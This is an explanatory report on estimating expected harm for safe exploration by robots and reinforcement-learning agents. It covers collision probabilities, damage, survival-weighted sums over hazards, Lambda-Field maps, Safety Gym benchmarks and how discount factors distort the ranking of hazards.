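# Expected-harm estimation for safe exploration: collision probability, damage and distance to hazards

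## What is expected harm, and why would an exploring agent estimate it?

Expected-harm estimation is a way for an agent, such as a robot or a program that acts on its own, to avoid harm while exploring surroundings it does not yet understand. For each hazard, the agent estimates the chance of reaching it, the chance of a collision once there, and the damage the collision would do. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm, and the agent can then prefer actions that keep it low. A hazard is any object, place or state that can cause damage if the agent runs into it. A collision is the harmful event itself, such as hitting a wall or entering a forbidden area. The method has no standard name. Papers use the terms "risk", "danger" or "cost", often for slightly different quantities, and the ideas come partly from machine learning and partly from safety engineering.

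### Why a learning agent has to take chances

Most of the relevant work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state (its position and speed, say) and picks an action. The action moves it to a new state and earns it a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and an episode is one run, from a starting state to the end of the task or to a time limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as the expected value of

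$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, normally below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An exploring agent learns what its actions do by trying them, so it has to take some actions that look worse than the best one it knows. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. García and Fernández point out that most methods of this kind don't take danger into account. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and by then it may be too late to avoid the harm. In one of their examples, a robot helicopter is learning to hover, and random actions can crash it repeatedly. After a crash, it cannot recover on its own.

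Exploration can also mean moving through unknown terrain to map it. A rover doing this may follow a fixed policy and learn nothing about how to drive, but it doesn't know where the ditches are. A robot arm learning to pour tea in a familiar kitchen has the opposite problem, because it has a map of everything in the room but doesn't yet know what its own movements will do. Both can hit something, and the same expected-harm estimate applies to both, though different parts of it are uncertain.

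*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the name "safe exploration" familiar by listing it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper describes the problem as ensuring that exploratory actions do not lead to harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This wording implies weighing harm against benefit, since what the agent learns might justify some harm. In the paper's example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

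Amodei and colleagues accept that a fixed rule, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that such rules would be enough for a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where many things can go wrong and some of them are unknown. But they think an agent can often predict danger from very little information. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs hardly any prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

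García and Fernández, writing a year earlier, sound less optimistic. They argue that in a high-risk environment, no agent can avoid every bad state without some outside knowledge. I think these positions are closer than they look, because the tiger example also depends on a small amount of outside knowledge. Estimating expected harm also requires outside knowledge at first, because an agent that has not yet had a collision has no collision data of its own. Its first estimates must come from a designer's guess, a simulation, a teacher or experience with similar hazards.

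### Probability and severity together

Safety engineers have an established definition of risk that suits this purpose. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft technical standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online electrotechnical vocabulary, gives the definition in the same words and credits the guide's 1999 edition. In this report, damage means severity, or how bad a collision is once it happens.

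The definition of expected harm needs both severity and probability, as a caged lion shows. A lion can do extremely severe damage, but a visitor outside a sound cage runs almost no risk because contact is so unlikely. Someone who considered only severity would close the zoo anyway. If a keeper leaves the cage open, the risk rises sharply even though the severity is unchanged. Visitors stub their toes on the kerb far more often than they meet the lion, so an agent that ranked dangers by probability alone would focus its caution on the kerb, even on a day when the cage door was loose. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, also combines the level of a hazard with the likelihood that it will cause harm.

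ISO/IEC then break the probability down further. It depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a moving agent a simpler split is enough. The reach probability is the chance that the agent gets as far as a given hazard, which corresponds roughly to exposure. The conditional collision probability is the chance of a collision given that the agent has got there, and it absorbs both the event and any last-moment avoidance. For one hazard, then:

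$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{reach}) \times \text{damage}$$

The multiplication follows from ordinary probability. If the agent must reach a hazard before colliding with it, the product of the first two factors is the overall probability of a collision. Multiplying that by the damage gives the average loss, provided that at most one collision happens. If the damage varies between collisions, the third factor is the average damage per collision.

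Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with an open stairwell. It reaches the stairwell on 30% of its trips, falls in on 5% of those occasions, and needs 200 hours of repair after a fall. The expected harm per trip is 0.3 × 0.05 × 200, or 3 hours of repair. This average can mislead, partly because no single trip leads to 3 hours of repair. Out of 1,000 trips, 15 require 200 hours each and the other 985 require none.

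Estimating the factors separately is useful because different measures act on different factors. A detour lowers the reach probability, a slower approach lowers the conditional collision probability, and a net across the stairwell lowers the damage. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a similar point with a risk equation of hazard times exposure times vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce these three factors, respectively, by using less dangerous substances, standing farther from the town, or giving its workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign in that equation only indicates that the factors interact, and they do not correspond one for one with the three above. Expected harm is a literal product, so the reach and collision estimates have to be actual probabilities rather than scores that merely rise with danger. When there are several hazards,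 the agent adds up the products, taking into account which hazard it would meet first.

### The usual alternative: a limit on cost per episode

Researchers in reinforcement learning more often handle safety with a budget. In a constrained Markov decision process the environment returns two numbers at each step, a reward $r_t$ for the task and a cost $c_t$ for unsafe behaviour, and the agent seeks the policy that solves

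$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost per episode at or below a limit $d$ that a person has chosen. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard way to state the safe exploration problem.

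The case for a safety limit rests on the problems with a simpler approach, subtracting a penalty from the reward. A designer who wants a certain level of safety cannot work out the matching penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does not account for the requirement that the agent stay safe throughout training, which a limit at least states directly.

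García and Fernández had already listed drawbacks of constraints in general. Someone has to choose the threshold, which can easily be too loose or too strict, and the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The second drawback seems to me more serious. A limit on an average only weakly restricts any particular episode, and an algorithm that meets the limit after a million steps may have exceeded it for most of those steps. Ray and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that researchers also report the average cost per step over the whole of training.

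Ray and colleagues also discuss a critique from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making agents behave as their users intend. The critique is that constraints only move the difficulty, because a designer can write a bad cost function as easily as a bad reward function. They reply that an agent can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards, and that costs probably carry over better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They present this as a conjecture, and their evidence does not establish it.

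If the cost of each collision equals its damage, the expected total cost that the budget limits is the expected harm of the episode, summed over everything the agent might hit. But this is a single total, so it doesn't show whether a high cost came from going near hazards too often or from handling them badly once the agent was there.

### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced the first, to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while learning. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box across a cluttered floor. Combining these three tasks with three robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three levels of clutter gives 18 environments with dangers and 9 without. The software rearranges the layout at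 the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

The benchmark's "hazards" are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost while inside one. By default the cost is 1 at any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins can also carry a cost, and they are hazards in the wider sense. The robot senses its surroundings through a simulated lidar, which has a separate ring of range readings for each kind of object. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the readings as coarse and notes that the circles often lie on the way to the goal.

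In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting the original to its physics simulator was no longer supported. They kept the circular zones and added new robots, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which the agent receives only camera images. Later papers tend to reuse the same layouts. The goal task in *Safe CoR* (2024) has eight hazard areas, and the button task has five hazard areas and four moving obstacles. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25.

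With a cost of 1 per step, that limit lets an agent spend 25 steps of every episode inside a forbidden circle and still count as safe. This is harmless when the circle is painted on a simulated floor, but it would make no sense for a real stairwell, where the first step inside would wreck the robot. The default cost also gives brushing against a vase the same weight as crashing into a pillar.

Safety conflicts with performance in these tasks. Ray and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and with a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty during training to meet a cost limit. Averaged over the 18 environments, the second version reduced the cost in excess of the limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but its return fell to 24% of plain PPO's.

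A cost that applies only inside the circle also gives an approaching agent no warning. One step from the edge, the cost is 0, just as it is on the far side of the floor. The range readings change as the robot gets closer, but nothing in the task marks a nearby circle as dangerous. In practice, the agent has to enter circles before it can learn that a circle close ahead tends to precede a cost.

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, avoid this by building distance into the measure of danger itself. Their safety index is

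$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot{d}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, and $\dot{d}$ the rate at which the distance changes; $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are settings. The index rises as the robot gets closer, and it rises further if the robot is closing in fast, since $\dot{d}$ is then negative. A controller that pushes the index down whenever it reaches zero therefore reacts before there is any contact. The index is no probability, though, and it takes no account of how bad the contact would be.

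### How variously papers define risk

The literature uses "risk" for several different quantities. García and Fernández describe work that equates it with the variance of the return, the worst possible outcome, or the probability of ending in an error state such as a crash. The last of these is the probability part of expected harm, without the damage. The worst-case criterion considers damage but ignores probability, and in one test on a simulated cliff it made an agent so pessimistic that its caution did more harm than good. Variance differs from both because it can be zero even when harm is certain, as with a robot that drives into the same ditch on every run.

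In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. They recorded 178 "risk factors" and sorted them into 13 types. The largest type, with 36 entries, consists of states that the agent should avoid but can survive. Another 32 entries are states that end the task. The rest include random movements, random starting positions, user-made rules, pollution and adversaries. Only six entries involve "danger sense", meaning that the agent has some measure of how unsafe its current state is, such as its distance to the nearest dangerous area.

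Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that about half of the risk factors (90 of 178) involve only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, so an agent that knew its surroundings could avoid them altogether. They also recorded how often the bad outcome follows once the agent takes an action that can lead to it. In 112 cases it follows with certainty. They could not assign a frequency to 35 of the factors, and none of the rest had a probability below 1%. The experiments they surveyed hardly include cases like the loose cage door, where there is a small chance of something terrible.

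## How is expected harm added up over several hazards?

An agent can pass several hazards on a single trip, and a collision with one often ends the trip before the agent reaches the rest. The total expected harm is therefore a sum in which the harm expected at each hazard is weighted by the chance that the agent gets that far.

Number the hazards in the order in which the agent meets them. Let $p_k$ be the conditional collision probability at hazard $k$, and $D_k$ the damage there. An agent that always keeps going arrives at hazard $k$ only if it has come through every earlier one, each with probability $1-p_j$. No run can have more than one first hit, so the contributions simply add:

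$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-p_j)\right] p_k\, D_k$$

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a kerb, an icy ramp and the edge of a loading dock, and any collision ends its trip. Damage is measured in hours of repair.

| Hazard | Chance of surviving so far | Conditional collision probability | Damage | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Icy ramp | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
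| Loading dock | 0.72 | 0.5 | 50 | 18 |

The expected harm is 20.0 hours. The robot passes all three hazards without a collision with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the probability of at least one collision is 0.64.

If a robot never turns back, its probability of reaching a hazard equals its probability of surviving up to that point. If the robot turns back before the dock half the time, it reaches the dock on 36% of trips instead of 72%, which lowers the dock's term to 9 and the expected harm to 11.0.

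The expected harm also depends on the order of the hazards. Moving the dock to the start of the route leaves the chance of a collision at 0.64 but raises the expected harm to 26.0. Removing the kerb raises the expected harm from 20.0 to 22.0, because robots that would have broken down there with little harm now continue to the ramp and the dock. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor reason to install kerbs, since a railing at the dock would reduce the harm far more.

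### When a plain sum is enough

Without the survival probabilities, the expected damage is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.2 hours. This sum is correct if collisions do not end the run, because the robot can then be damaged at the kerb, the ramp and the dock, and the expected total always equals the sum of the expected damages. If collisions do end the run, the sum wrongly includes damage after the run has ended, which adds 0.2 hours at the ramp and 7 hours at the dock.

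The error is small when collisions are rare. If each probability is a tenth as large, the plain sum is 2.72 and the survival-weighted sum is 2.64. This difference would usually be much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

The cost budgets common in reinforcement learning avoid double counting without an explicit survival factor. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) stop adding up costs when the agent enters a terminal state. If a crash leads to that state, later steps add nothing. So it is safe to add up costs from actual runs, but not conditional probabilities taken from a map of hazards.

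Many cases lie in between. If a bump against the kerb does damage but never stops the robot, only the ramp should reduce the chance of reaching the dock. The terms are then 0.2, 2 and 20, which add up to an expected harm of 22.2.

### From separate hazards to a continuous path

Bushes, rubble and tall grass are hard to list as separate objects. *Lambda-Field* (Laconte, Debain and colleagues, 2019) replaces the list with a map that gives every point a collision intensity $\lambda$, the expected number of collisions per square metre that the robot crosses.

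To get from the list to the map, cut the path into patches of area $\Delta a$, so small that the chance of a collision in one patch is $\lambda\,\Delta a$. The chance of crossing them all safely is a product of factors $1-\lambda\,\Delta a$, just as with the kerb and the ramp. As the patches shrink, this product approaches an exponential, and the probability of at least one collision on a path of total area $A$ becomes

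$$P(\text{collision}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^A \lambda(a)\,da\right)$$

Here $a$ is the area that the front of the robot has swept so far. The probability density of the first collision at $a$ is the local intensity times the chance of having survived up to there:

$$f(a) = \lambda(a)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^a \lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

For any damage function $r(a)$, the expected harm is $\int_0^A f(a)\,r(a)\,da$. Setting $r$ to 1 everywhere gives the collision probability. Laconte and colleagues set $r$ to the momentum the robot would lose on impact, so their expected harm is in units of momentum.

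A computer has to store the map in cells. If each cell has area $\Delta a$ and a constant intensity $\lambda_i$, the integral turns back into a sum:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i \exp\left(-\Delta a\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\right)\left[1-\exp(-\Delta a\,\lambda_i)\right] r_i$$

This is the same sum as for the delivery robot, with $1-\exp(-\Delta a\,\lambda_i)$ as the conditional collision probability. In one example from the 2019 paper, a robot crosses 58 cells of intensity 0.1 and one of intensity 2, each with an area of 0.04 square metres. The exponent is 0.04 × 7.8, or 0.312, and the collision probability is 0.27. The one dense cell contributes about a quarter of the exponent.

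### Estimating intensity from a laser scanner

A lidar scanner emits laser beams and measures how far each one travels before something reflects it. For each map cell, the mapping software counts the hits $h$ (beams that ended there) and the misses $m$ (beams that passed through). Because the scanner is slightly inaccurate, a hit only locates the obstacle to within a small error region of area $e$.

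Laconte and colleagues choose the intensities that make the recorded beams most probable. In their model a beam behaves like a tiny robot: it survives every cell it crosses and has its first collision inside the error region. If the intensity is constant within that region, the best estimate for a cell is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{e}\ln\left(1+\frac{h}{m}\right)$$

For a cell as large as the error region, with 10 hits and 30 misses, the formula gives a collision probability of 0.25, which is the share of beams that stopped in the cell.

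A cell with no hits gets an intensity of zero, even if only one beam has passed through it. The software therefore also computes a 95% interval from the scanner's error rates, and the planner checks the expected harm at the upper end of that interval. The constant-intensity assumption also spreads each obstacle over its error region, which can close off a narrow corridor that the robot would fit through.

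The usual alternative is an occupancy grid, which stores the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. Multiplying the probabilities that a path's cells are free, then subtracting the product from 1, gives a collision probability that depends on cell size. If each cell has an occupancy probability of 0.1, a path across two cells has a collision probability of 0.19. If the same ground is divided into cells half as long, still at 0.1 each, the path crosses four cells and its collision probability rises to 0.34. This happens because the multiplication treats neighbouring cells as independent, although the same obstacle often fills both. With intensities, halving a cell's area halves its contribution to the exponent, so the total stays the same.

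### What the field tests found

In *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments*, Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of map on a real robot and showed why the grid handles sparse obstacles poorly. As readings accumulate, the grid's estimate for a cell tends towards 0 or 1, so a cell that stops 49% of the beams ends up marked as free space, while the Lambda-Field estimate stays near 49%.

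They tested this on a wire fence. From the robot's starting position, most lidar beams passed through the wire, and both maps wrongly showed free space. The robot then turned so that more beams hit the fence. After 20 seconds, the Lambda-Field showed the whole fence as an obstacle, while the grid still treated more than 20% of it as free. Shortly afterwards, the robot moved again and the lidar lost sight of parts of the fence. The grid then had the lower average error, but its map of the fence still had holes, which matter more than average error for a robot looking for a way through. On a roundabout planted with small bushes, the Lambda-Field kept much of the planting that the grid discarded.

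Tall grass blocks laser beams, but a robot can drive through it, so the estimate needs one more factor. The team multiplied each cell's intensity by the probability that an obstacle there is heavy enough to stop the robot, so harmless contacts no longer end the run. They gave grass a 5% chance of hiding something immovable, such as a rock. When they allowed no expected harm, the robot drove around the grass. When they allowed a little, it drove through slowly, and when they told it that the grass hid nothing, it crossed at full speed. As printed, the formula behind these runs seems to apply the 5% twice, once in the intensity and again in the average impact force. If so, it understates the harm of driving through grass.

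The kerb effect also appeared in this experiment. At one moment, lowering the intensities raised the expected harm, because the planned path led out of the grass onto ground where the software assumed every obstacle was immovable. With lower intensities, the robot was less likely to stop in the grass and so more likely to reach that ground.

In *Risk-Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots in Unknown 3D Environments*, Randriamiarintsoa, Laconte and colleagues (2023) applied the same sum to speed bumps, with damage measured as the energy the wheels absorb. They used real sensor data and simulated the driving. With a limit of 0 joules, the robot went around the bump. With 3 joules it crossed the bump slowly, and with 40 joules it crossed faster.

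In all these tests, the robot's caution changed in the desired direction. But the teams did not check whether a robot with a predicted collision probability of, say, 0.27 collides about 27% of the time. Checking this would require letting the robot collide many times.

### Moving obstacles

When obstacles move, the intensity of a cell depends on when the robot crosses it. *Dynamic Lambda-Field* (Laconte, Randriamiarintsoa and colleagues, 2021) represents possible obstacles as thousands of particles, each with a position, a speed, an intensity and a class (pedestrian, car or fixed cell). The software moves the particles forward in time and adds up the intensities of every particle that could be in a cell when the robot crosses it.

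Expected harm also depends on what the robot would hit, since hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car cause different damage. If several obstacles could reach a cell, the method divides the collision probability among them in proportion to their intensities. With a pedestrian at intensity 3 and a car at 1, the pedestrian accounts for three quarters of the chance of a collision there. The method then multiplies each share by the damage for that kind of obstacle, adds the products, and weights the sum by survival as before.

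In 50 simulated runs with a single approaching obstacle, the estimates of speed and direction settled in under 2 seconds. The software recognised a pedestrian after about 1 second, but it could not distinguish a slow car from a group of people walking together. At a real crossroads, the robot let a car pass in the other lane without braking and stopped for a pedestrian who turned abruptly into its path. The team had capped the robot's speed so that it could always stop at once. This run therefore did not test the harder choice between two unavoidable collisions.

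Research on driving uses the same sum with time in place of area. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) multiplies the probability of an accident at each future moment by its predicted damage and by the chance of having survived until then, and integrates over time. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) adds an escape rate, which covers anything a driver might do to avoid the accident and has the same effect as turning back before the dock. If accidents occur at a constant rate of 0.1 per second and escapes at 0.4, the chance of an accident levels off at 0.2 as the prediction runs longer, whereas without escapes it would climb towards 1.

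### Independence between hazards

The survival-weighted sum is exact if each $p_k$ is the probability of colliding with hazard $k$ given that the agent has survived all earlier hazards. In practice, an agent estimates each hazard's collision probability separately and multiplies the resulting survival probabilities. This assumes independence, meaning that surviving one hazard gives no information about the next.

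The expected harm from several hazards depends on how they are correlated, even when the probability of each stays the same. Suppose a robot has to cross two footbridges, each with a 50% chance of being rotten. A rotten bridge always collapses, which does 10 units of damage and ends the run. If the bridges are independent, the chance of a collapse is 75%. The expected harm is 5 from the first bridge plus 2.5 from the second, which the robot reaches only half the time, for a total of 7.5. If both bridges are made from the same timber, so that they are either both rotten or both sound, a robot that crosses the first will also cross the second, and the expected harm is only 5. If exactly one of the two is rotten, a collapse is certain and the expected harm is 10.

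The remedy is to revise the estimate for the next bridge after each crossing. With the shared timber, the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0, and with exactly one rotten bridge it rises to 1. The formula then gives the right answers, 5 and 10 respectively. The shared-timber pattern is probably the more common one for an exploring agent. A robot that does not know how well its wheels grip ice will misjudge every icy ramp in the same direction, so getting down one safely is good evidence about the rest.

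A similar problem arises with a single hazard when software checks a path at many points. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, distinguish three situations. If debris keeps falling, each moment brings a new chance of collision, so it is reasonable to treat the moments as independent. In a minefield, only newly covered ground can add danger. If the hazard is a fixed pillar whose exact position is unknown, that position is the same at every check, so the collision probability is the probability that the pillar stands anywhere in the area the robot will sweep.

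Treating the pillar like falling debris, as an independent risk at each position, gives absurd results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pillar blocks a short stretch of the path. Software that checks ten nearly identical positions along that stretch and multiplies the chances of avoiding a collision gets a collision probability of 0.65. With a hundred positions, the result is almost 1. Paiola and colleagues point out that assuming independence makes a collision look almost certain on any path if the path is divided finely enough.

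The Lambda-Field corresponds to the minefield, because only the front of the robot adds new area. This removes the dependence on cell size, but the map still treats separate patches of ground as independent, so a fallen tree across ten cells counts as ten unrelated chances of a collision.

### Total collision probability in simulated races

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, measured how much these assumptions matter. Their problem is a racing car that plans to overtake a rival whose movements it can only predict roughly. At each moment $t$ the method works out $P(t)$, the probability that the rectangles of the two cars overlap. It converts this into a collision rate and applies the same exponential as the Lambda-Field:

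$$\lambda(t) = \frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}, \qquad P(\text{collision}) = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

The test used 446 overtakes from a Formula One video game, with predictions of up to 6 seconds. The reference collision probability for each overtake was the share of 2,000 sampled paths for the rival car that led to a collision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.065 for the new method, 0.135 for the best competing method and 0.285 for the risk-density index of Paiola and colleagues. A method that multiplied survival chances over time steps as if they were independent had an average error of 0.450, which makes it almost useless. The new method took 1 millisecond per overtake, compared with 55 milliseconds for sampling the 2,000 paths.

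The reference paths came from the same prediction that the method received as input, so the test checks the summation, not the accuracy of the prediction.

The formula's result also depends implicitly on the choice of time unit, because $P(t)$ is a pure number, whereas a rate must be per unit of time. If $P(t)$ is 0.2 for one second, the formula gives 0.22 with time in seconds but 0.92 with time in tenths of a second. Measuring in seconds amounts roughly to assuming that overlaps one second apart are independent. This evidently suits overtaking at racing speed, but a slow warehouse robot might need a different unit. For several rivals, Weiss and Behl suggest adding the rates, which assumes that the rivals do not react to one another.

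Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, add the position distributions of all the moving obstacles and integrate the sum over a disk that moves with the vehicle. They rejected multiplying survival probabilities because the product can become too small to compute with on long trajectories. They call their result the expected number of collisions, but it is the expected total time that obstacles spend inside the disk, so an obstacle that stays there for two seconds counts twice as much as one that stays for one. This total is correct even when the obstacles' movements are correlated, but it is not a collision probability. Steppich and Gerdts leave the acceptable limit to be set from data.

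## How should the distance to a hazard count?

A distant hazard is usually less dangerous than a near one for three reasons. The agent has more chances to turn off or finish its task before reaching the hazard, which lowers the reach probability. Any collision would also happen later. Finally, the agent has more room to brake or steer away, which lowers the conditional collision probability.

The product that defines expected harm already covers two of these effects. Suppose a corridor has three side doors before an open stairwell, and a delivery robot has a 20% chance of leaving at each one. It then reaches the stairwell on about 51% of its trips (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it sees the stairwell early enough to slow down, its chance of falling in might drop from 5% to 1%. But the product does not include the delay before the harm. A fall that requires 200 hours of repair counts the same whether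 it happens in a second or in a minute. Counting the delay requires another factor, and learning methods normally use the discount factor.

Distance here means distance along the agent's route. A stairwell on the floor below may be 3 metres away in a straight line but 60 metres by the corridor.

### The discounted first hit

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, combine the chance and the timing of a collision in one number for each state. Let $h_t$ be 1 if the agent collides at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $d_t$ be 1 if the episode ends there. The value $V$ satisfies a recursive equation:

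$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_t + (1-h_t)(1-d_t)\,\gamma_c\,V(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

$\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for collisions, which may differ from the one for rewards. The value is 1 at a collision and 0 when an episode ends safely. Otherwise it is $\gamma_c$ times the value of the next state. If a collision is certain and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the value is 1 at contact, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier.

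Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns it into a sum:

$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma_c^{\,k}\, h_k \prod_{j<k}(1-h_j)(1-d_j)\right]$$

The product is 1 until the agent collides or the episode ends, and 0 afterwards, so it plays the same part as the survival probabilities in the sum over hazards. On any one run, at most one term is left, the one for the first hit. If the first hit comes at step $\tau$, that term equals $\gamma_c^{\,\tau}$. The value is therefore

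$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_c^{\,\tau}\right]$$

where runs without a collision count as 0.

A discount factor below 1 also guarantees that the equation has a single solution. Each time an algorithm updates a guess for $V$ using the right-hand side, the largest error becomes at most $\gamma_c$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to that solution. With $\gamma_c = 1$, these guarantees can fail. For a robot parked forever in a safe spot, the equation becomes $V = V$, which any number satisfies.

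Simsir and colleagues also show that the value is a probability. If a clock stops with probability $1-\gamma_c$ at each step, the value is the chance that the agent collides before the clock stops. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the clock runs for 9 steps on average.

This value does not include damage. Multiplying $\gamma_c^{\,\tau}$ by the damage of the first hit before taking the average would give a discounted expected harm.

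### Two hazards whose order flips

A small discounted value can mean that a collision is unlikely or that it is far off, and Simsir and colleagues warn against reading it as a plain collision probability. At a discount factor of 0.95, a certain collision 40 steps away and a 17% chance of a collision 5 steps away both give about 0.13.

This ambiguity can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes, each leading to a hazard that would do the same damage. The agent collides with hazard A with probability 0.9 after 40 steps on the first route, and with hazard B with probability 0.2 after 5 steps on the second.

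| Discount factor | Value for A | Value for B | Route that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.118 | B |
| 0.95 | 0.116 | 0.155 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.602 | 0.190 | A |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |

The ranking of the two routes flips where $0.9\,\gamma^{40} = 0.2\,\gamma^{5}$, which gives $\gamma^{35} = 2/9$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.958. Route A's expected harm is 4.5 times route B's, but a designer who set $\gamma$ to 0.95 would send the agent to A.

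The order can also depend on how often the agent makes decisions. At a discount factor of 0.97, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.17. If the same robot made decisions twice as often, the hazards would be 80 and 10 steps away, and the scores would be 0.08 and 0.15. B would then look worse, even though the building hasn't changed. To keep the order, the designer would have to replace the discount factor with its square root.

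Urgency is still one reason to discount more distant hazards. An agent that faces both hazards at once should deal with B first, because A can wait. That justifies acting on B sooner, but it doesn't make the route to A a good choice.

A better reason for discounting is that the agent may still turn away. If at every step there is a 5% chance that an operator steps in or a new sensor reading changes the plan, then $0.95^t$ is the probability that the danger still exists after $t$ steps. The discount factor is then part of the reach probability, so applying it to an estimate that already allows for turning away would count the same escape twice. The chance of escape is also rarely constant; on an icy slope, for example, it may be zero after the first metre.

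Long forecasts are also less reliable, because a model that predicts one step at a time carries its errors into the next prediction. But an unreliable forecast is not evidence of safety. An agent that has no useful forecast for step 40 should use the usual collision rate for such trips, whereas discounting lowers its estimate towards zero.

None of these reasons makes later damage smaller. Economists may discount a cost due in ten years, but 35 control steps often last only a few seconds. The undiscounted probability is therefore the better guide for choosing between routes, and the discount factor is mainly an aid to learning. An agent could also learn the value at two discount factors and recover the timing of a collision from the ratio of the two values. The ratio of the value at 0.95 to the value at 0.99 is 0.19 for A, which is $(0.95/0.99)^{40}$, and 0.81 for B, which is $(0.95/0.99)^{5}$.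 The recovered timing is exact only if the collision, when it happens, always comes at the same step.

### The reward penalty in RADPO

Simsir and colleagues use the first-hit value in a learning method called RADPO, which subtracts it from the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \beta\,\lambda\,V(s_{t+1})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is fixed, while $\lambda$ changes during training. When episodes finish, the software compares the recent average cost per episode $\hat J_c$ with the limit $d$. It then adds $\eta\,(\hat J_c - d)/d$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and keeps the result between 0 and 10. The actual costs thus determine the size of the penalty, which is applied where collisions are predicted. A robot therefore starts to lose reward as it approaches a forbidden circle, although the benchmark records no cost until the robot is inside.

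The policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random numbers into an action, here in 20 steps. For each state, the method draws 32 candidate actions and scores them with a learned estimate of future penalised reward. It then trains the network to produce the higher-scoring ones more often. The method needs no model of how the robot moves.

The experiments used $\gamma_c = 0.9$, which makes the penalty for B almost nine times that for A in a single evaluation of the two hazards above. But the agent receives a penalty at every step, so an agent heading for A receives 40 penalties of increasing size. With the reward discount of 0.99, and leaving out $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the penalties add up to about 6.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The total therefore ranks A as worse, by more than the probabilities justify. Repeating the penalty largely makes up for the steep discount, provided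 that the learned estimate of future reward reflects the later penalties at the point where the agent chooses its route.

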